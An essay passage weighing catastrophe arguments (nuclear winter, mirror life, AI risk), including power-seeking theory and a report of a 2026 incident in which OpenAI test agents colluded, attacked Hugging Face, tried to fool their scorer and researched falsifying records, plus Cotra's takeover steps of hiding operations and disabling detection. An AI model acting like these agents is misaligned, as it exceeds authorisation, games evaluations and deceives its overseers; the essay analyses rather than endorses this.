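In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review, which a National Academies committee published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee followed the argument step by step, from the weapons used to the fuel, the fires, the soot and the rise of the smoke. It considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to larger exchanges, but left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage.

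The committee recommended that different groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. This would show which disagreements come from the models and which from assumptions about cities and fires, though it wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as still divided.

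People disagree about nuclear winter partly because they use the term for different conclusions, such as freezing summers, a worldwide famine or the end of humanity. Ord calls extinction a live possibility. Someone could reasonably think extinction very unlikely and still expect hundreds of millions of people to starve, since a few degrees of cooling can ruin a harvest without threatening the species.

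### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though some scientists had hoped to.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* and accompanied by a long technical report, argued that nobody should create mirror life. Two of the 38 authors, writing in Think Global Health, say that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research plans. But because all 38 wrote the paper together, they shouldn't be counted as 38 independent sources.

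The argument that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe requires every step in it to happen. Somebody must become able to make a mirror bacterium, and it must get out of the laboratory, accidentally or deliberately. It must then survive and spread. The defences of people, animals and plants must fail to stop it, and so must any human response.

The article's wording shows which premises its authors trusted most. They thought progress would probably make mirror bacteria possible, and Think Global Health gives a timeframe of 10 to 30 years. They also thought the bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, because these often work by recognising the shapes of molecules. They were less sure how well the bacteria would do in the wild, and said only that they could not rule out an organism that spread through many ecosystems and killed a large share of the species in them.

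So the weakest premise is also the one needed to get from a dangerous infection to a global catastrophe. The most direct test would be to make the organism, which is what the authors want to prevent. Scientists can study parts of the question in other ways, for instance with mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce, but they then have to infer from the results how the organism itself would behave.

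Filling in the details raised the authors' credence. They wrote that they had begun as sceptics and become deeply concerned. Outsiders can't simply adopt the same change in credence, because the authors also chose which questions to investigate. A notice in *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists meetings planned to scrutinise the findings, including one at the National University of Singapore.

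Much of the disagreement since then has been about how to respond to the risk. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" proposed that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The chemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* the same year that mirror organisms are still very far off, and that fear of them shouldn't stop research on the molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

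These positions differ less than they seem to. Little is lost by banning the final step while the technology is at least ten years away, but a ban on the earlier steps would mean giving up real benefits and would need a stronger argument. Where to draw the line depends on which research brings the organism closer to being made, and experts in the field can study that without first agreeing on how bad the organism would be.

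### Why only one argument was answered

Physicists could answer the ignition argument without knowing the true value of every quantity. They assumed the most dangerous value for each, and the reaction still died out in their calculation. Later measurements could only strengthen the conclusion, unless they revealed a process that the calculation had left out.

The same method doesn't work for nuclear winter. The results range from a global famine with the most dangerous values to a few cool summers or less with the least dangerous, so researchers have to find out which values are right. Many of those values, such as how much of a city would burn, also depend on what commanders choose to attack, which researchers can't learn by measuring smoke.

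The method would work for mirror life if someone found one premise that failed even on the most dangerous assumptions. Evidence that no mirror bacterium could grow outside a laboratory would be enough, regardless of what the bacteria might do to an immune system. Without such a premise, evaluators have to judge how probable each part of the argument is.

The three arguments also differed in how safely people could get the missing evidence. Oak Ridge could fire a few nitrogen nuclei at others without endangering the atmosphere, because the danger lay in a chain reaction, not a single collision. Climate scientists can observe forest fires. Biologists can't be as confident that studying a few mirror bacteria is safe, since a single one that can reproduce may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

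### Why famous cases can't give a base rate

The fraction of past catastrophe arguments that turned out to be right would be a useful starting credence for a new sketch. Counting the cases people remember is not a reliable way to estimate it, because they are not a fair sample of all the sketches ever proposed.

As an invented example, suppose people have proposed 1,000 sketches and 50 of them (5%) describe a real danger. The table shows what someone would find by looking only at the famous ones.

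| Which sketches become famous | Famous and real | Famous and mistaken | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the real dangers, 2% of the mistaken ones | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 2% of the real dangers, 10% of the mistaken ones | 1 | 95 | 1% |

The first row could be accurate if experts mostly ignore bad arguments and develop good ones. The second could be accurate if engineers fix real dangers without publicity while journalists retell the strangest mistakes. Nobody knows which row is more accurate, so the famous cases are compatible with almost any underlying rate.

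The choice of main example can also make sketch arguments look reliable, as ozone depletion does, or foolish, as atmospheric ignition, grey goo and the collider disasters do. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in it over Antarctica. Reactions on icy clouds, which the original argument had not included, were part of the cause.

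The bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the cosmic-ray argument also affects any list of extinction warnings. Nobody would be alive to record a warning that came true, so every warning on the list has failed to come true so far, however serious the risks were. Nuclear winter, by contrast, is a claim about what would follow a nuclear war, so the absence of such a war is not evidence for or against it.

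Even a fair sample would have to be much larger than three. If 60% of all sketches described real dangers, three picked at random would all be mistaken about 6% of the time. People would also have to agree on what counts as a success. The ozone argument was right about the damage but missed an important cause, and the nuclear winter argument might prove right about famine but wrong about extinction.

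A better sample would include dull and forgotten warnings as well as dramatic ones. For example, it could cover every warning of worldwide disaster that one scientific journal published in a given decade. Following up each warning could show how often further work made it look more serious, which is easier to count than how often a catastrophe happened. The sample would still miss worries that were never published, and it would contain no case of human extinction.

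## How complete is the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe?

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are very capable and goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that are harmful to people.
3. Such goals give a system reasons to seek power.
4. People will fail to stop the systems that seek it.

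If all four are true, AI systems will end up controlling the future, at great cost to people.

The argument has a strong and a weak version. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the strong version, in which people never work out how to give AI systems acceptable goals and the systems take control. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the weak version, in which the systems' goals "may tend to be bad" and there is "some chance" of a bad future. The weak version has fewer gaps because it claims less, but "some chance" could mean 1% or 60%. Someone who accepts the weak version still needs a reason to accept the strong one.

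### The gaps that Garfinkel and Grace found

In 2018 most of the published case consisted of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, complained that it relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" and toy stories. In the best known of these, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclips, and it turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed more than a dozen gaps, though she didn't claim that nobody could fill them. For each one she described how the world might look if it turned out to matter, which gives readers something to check.

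In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered that others had already dealt with Grace's points, or that the points don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument.

The term "goal-directed" in the first premise is vague. A perfect maximiser always does whatever best serves one fixed goal, so it has a use for almost every resource. A thermostat also brings about an outcome, but it doesn't seek more resources to do so. Grace notes that no physical machine can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too hard, so every real system is somewhere in between. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move north", without looking for strange new ways to get the house tidy. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably, and buyers of AI may too.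 If so, the first premise could be true of systems like the tidying robot, while the third requires something closer to a maximiser.

Jenner and Treutlein avoid this change of meaning by counting a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever goes on inside it. People will want AI to do things that nobody can do today, such as preventing all diseases. A system that reliably did so would have to find new methods, and Jenner and Treutlein expect many of those methods to include acquiring resources or manipulating people. With this definition, the argument needs an additional premise, that methods for very hard tasks are usually dangerous. They admit that they rely on intuition to judge which tasks are hard enough for this to hold.

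The second premise depends on how harmful a slightly wrong goal would be. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. For example, a machine whose goals left out boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that a face without a nose is just as wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, because they learn from examples and not from a list somebody wrote from memory. Garfinkel similarly notes that machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exact rules for either. Grace adds that people's values also differ, so an AI system whose values differed from yours as much as your neighbour's do might not be a great disaster.

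The best reply distinguishes a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere, which may do little harm, from one that is right in ordinary situations but badly wrong in a few. Suppose a company trains a system to keep a building safe and judges its success from camera footage. The system may learn to doctor the footage, which earns the same reward as keeping the building safe. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the judges see only the footage. A face generator doesn't have this problem because it copies faces that already exist, but nobody has examples of superhuman work to copy. This reply shows that harmful errors are possible and how they could escape notice, but not how often they would be catastrophic.

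Grace also argues that a harmful goal is dangerous only if it is long-term, since a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend time accumulating resources. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a goal a few years away is long-term enough if a system could take over the world within a year. This reply defends the second premise by assuming that a system could take over that quickly, which is most of what the fourth premise claims.

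On the fourth premise, the classic stories describe one system suddenly becoming far more capable than everything else. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel doubted such jumps and described AI systems taking over one task after another. He thought that by the time any system could do everything a person can, people would have lived with other very capable systems for years and would probably have seen smaller failures. He granted that a warning doesn't guarantee a response, and gave climate change as an example.

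Grace objects that people owe their power mostly to shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace concludes that a system somewhat cleverer than any one person would be much less powerful than humanity. Jenner and Treutlein largely accept this but expect developers to keep building more capable systems until one is as powerful as humanity. One reader of their reply objected that the capability needed for this will keep rising, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some AI systems to guard against others.

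The least complete of the four premises concerns how fast AI and its safeguards will improve relative to each other, which neither side knows. Jenner and Treutlein worry that safety methods might work well up to some level of AI ability and then fail abruptly, or that people might not notice a slow failure. If either happened, Garfinkel's early warnings would be little help.

Grace also tests the whole argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match anyone else's, they are far more capable than individuals, and they seek power, but few people expect them to end humanity. There are good answers, such as that corporations consist of people, who coordinate badly and can't quickly become much more capable. Her point is that the argument must include such answers as premises. Here the missing premise is that AI systems can outgrow the limits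 that constrain human organisations.

Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Garfinkel also still thought AI safety more promising than most other work aimed at the long-term future.

For years, few people looked for gaps in the argument. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* agrees with Garfinkel that "we have no good critics", because sceptical AI researchers thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth their time. Garfinkel recalls in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that a 2018 post arguing against sudden jumps changed many minds, and he sees no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

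Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI risk stays constant while their reasons for it change. This can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but people also change their reasons when they repair an argument, as physicists repeatedly did with their case that colliders were safe.

### How one premise became a theorem

The third premise has had the most formal attention. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014 argued informally for instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system the same intermediate aims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lists four of these aims: staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because a system that no longer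 exists can't achieve anything.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states, collects a reward in each, and always follows the best plan. They measured the power of a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst. Shutting down comes first in 6 of them, so staying on is the best plan in the other 18, or 75%. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99%. Turner and colleagues showed more generally that in any world with the right symmetry between its options, most ways of distributing the rewards favour the choice that keeps more options open.

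Before 2021, the claim that "most goals favour gaining power" was plausible but had no exact meaning. The theorem filled that one gap by defining the claim precisely and proving it true in these simplified worlds.

But Garfinkel had already objected to arguments of this kind in 2020. He pointed out that most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet we don't expect to fly in such aeroplanes, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random either. If they could make nine systems in ten prefer to shut down whenever a person asked, only one in ten would have a reason to stay on, however many outcomes staying on made possible. The theorem doesn't address whether developers can do that, which is the question in the second premise.

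The difficulty of gaining power also matters. Grace remarks that she would like some good romance, and that controlling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it is so hard to achieve that the idea is laughable. In the example above, staying on has no downside. Suppose instead that each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, and that staying on subtracts 0.5 from that value because people resist. Staying on is then best for only about 27% of goals, and for only about 50% even with a million outcomes. An AI system might gain power more easily than Grace could, but somebody has to show how much more easily.

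Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the result can hold even if an agent doesn't follow the best possible plan, as long as changing its goal can redirect its behaviour in the right way. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar studied a trained agent that has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions about which goal it learns, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

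In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what ideally rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that they would be biased towards keeping their desires unchanged, as Bostrom had predicted, and also towards leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

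Gallow's and Turner's results are compatible. Both researchers found that agents tend to keep their options open, but they differ about how much this tells us. An agent can keep its options open without overpowering anybody, for example by declining to shut down or by saving money. Supporting the third premise, as people worried about AI use it, also requires evidence about what real AI systems want, what they expect to lose from resistance, and whether their easiest way to gain more options involves harming people.

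### Near-certainty and the 2025 book

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves little room for doubt. A claim that strong needs every premise to be nearly certain, so a critic can seriously weaken it by finding one gap. Barnett and colleagues criticized the theory of alien goals for making too few testable predictions, and other reviewers focused on different gaps.

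The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that the book slides from claiming that an AI's goals won't match ours exactly to claiming that it will want to take over. This is Grace's question about how close is close enough. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, thought its case needed a sudden leap in ability that the book did too little to defend. Max Harms, a colleague of Soares, replied that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The book argues that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. That is a good reason to distrust methods tested on weaker systems, but it gives less reason for near-certainty that they will fail, because some methods do work the first time.

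The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replaced the book's near-certainty with an estimate made by multiplying five probabilities. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that further research also fails, 40% that no early disaster scares people into stopping, and 80% that the system could then defeat humanity. The result is about 2.6%. The two 30% figures deserve the most suspicion. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, and further research is more likely to fail too. Raising the second 30% to 60% would double his result.

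Even so, he wrote that the world should do much more to prevent an AI catastrophe. A defender of the book welcomed that statement but rejected much of his reasoning. Although they disagreed about whether the risk was small or overwhelming, both thought it was large enough to act on.

### Are the arguments against the risk any more complete?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments that critics of AI risk often make in the press, without trying to reproduce any one critic's views exactly. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, so the team has an interest too, but it sets out every premise for readers to check.

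According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects are supposed to draw attention away from the harms AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. They think ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the investment, and they note that California's governor signed several bills on current harms such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. But a few bills are not enough to establish how a worldwide debate affects people's attention. Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion is about how people should spend their time, so someone could accept it and still put the chance of catastrophe at 30%.

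According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, and since we already have good reasons to reduce these, there is little need to study AI takeover too. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which several researchers, working separately and sensibly, publish results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call their lack of coordination a kind of frailty, but then every harm from any technology comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps us decide what to do. The premise is therefore either doubtful or trivial, which was also Scriven's complaint about historical laws.

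The Checkpoints Argument bears most directly on the probability of catastrophe. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it use dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each point. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off, though he later became more worried.

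This argument concludes that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, but to be reassuring it also needs the premise that they *will*. Suppose each of the five checkpoints has a 50% chance of stopping the danger. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. But fierce competition between companies or countries could weaken all of them at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such competition, and each checkpoint has a 10% chance of working if it happens and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Each checkpoint still has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that all five fail rises to about 13%.

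Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, manipulating people and hiding copies of itself. Their reply also has gaps. It relies on a definition of superintelligence that includes superhuman planning and persuasion, and then offers a how-possibly story, an account of what such a system might do. They have better evidence about the first checkpoint. In 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause the development of more powerful systems for six months, and no leading company did.

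None of the three arguments includes a reason to think AI systems will have good goals. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If she is right, the second premise fails, but her quoted remark is also a sketch, just as the premise is.

### What the Hugging Face incident is evidence for

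In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, many of the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators found in six days at OpenAI.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They split the work of finding a general way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and others researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done.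 A discussion of the report quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

This is strong evidence that current AI systems can take large-scale, coordinated action that nobody authorised. It bears most on the first premise. Grace wrote that if the pressure towards goal-directed AI turned out to be weak, people would mostly want systems that transform inputs, such as image generators, and companies could easily avoid agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments alone, so that objection looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

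The incident also gives the third premise some support. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and they sought access, allies and influence over their own assessment to achieve it. One reader of Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, and that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. That reading attributes milder motives to the agents, but it is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since they argued that an ordinary goal is enough to produce such behaviour.

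The support for the second premise is weaker. The agents behaved harmfully, but nobody has shown that they had a lasting goal that conflicts with human welfare. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators say they noted any important redactions.

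As for the fourth premise, people lost control for a while and then regained it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after that, but OpenAI later deactivated the model most involved. The incident is therefore not evidence that people have lost control of AI for good, or that they would lose it to a more capable system. It is the kind of smaller failure that Garfinkel expected to come first. Whether it makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how companies and governments respond.

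Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. Writing for herself, not METR, she compared the attack with the cheating known from six months earlier and felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the remaining steps she describes, agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, interfere with the systems that should detect it, and bring newer models into the group. The company hands over more and more of its work, and eventually governments and armies depend on the same systems. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

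Being halfway to a catastrophe doesn't imply a 50% chance of one, because each remaining step is a premise that needs its own support and a point where people could intervene. Cotra worries that future agents will be better at hiding what they do, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

Invented figures can illustrate how much such evidence changes the probability of the argument's conclusion. Suppose a reader gives the four premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, each assuming the ones before it, for a product of 2.7%. If the Hugging Face incident persuades her to raise the third premise to 0.9, the product rises to about 4%. Even if she became certain of the first three premises, it would be only 10%, because she still thinks people would probably stop the systems in time. A second reader who gives the fourth premise 0.8 but otherwise agrees with her would go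 from about 22% to 32% on the same evidence. The gap between the two readers would therefore grow from about 19 to 28 percentage points.

### Do arguments change anyone's forecast?

When AI Impacts published its ten arguments, it asked readers to vote on whether they found each one compelling. The list included the argument from badly aimed goals and the "second species" argument, that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and so would lose control to something more intelligent than they are. Several readers objected to the voting question. One pointed out that it doesn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "existential risk is likely". Someone who found an argument a compelling case for a 5% risk might vote yes or no, depending on which question she thought she was answering. Another reader wanted people to say how far each argument alone would change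 their odds of a catastrophe. Without those estimates, the votes don't show how much risk people think each argument establishes.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young also tried the arguments on members of the American public. They found the first results so confusing that they ran the survey four times (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 2024). They call it a "small and scrappy poll", so it can't show how the public as a whole would respond.

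The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful test in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and paid them to spend eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. Over that time, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

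The two groups had also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one point.

There were too few participants to show that arguments never persuade people, and these participants had thought about AI before they arrived. A newcomer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have more to learn from an argument than someone who has already rejected it. When the two groups were asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about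 how soon AI could do such damage and how bad it would be, rather than whether AI could ever do great harm.
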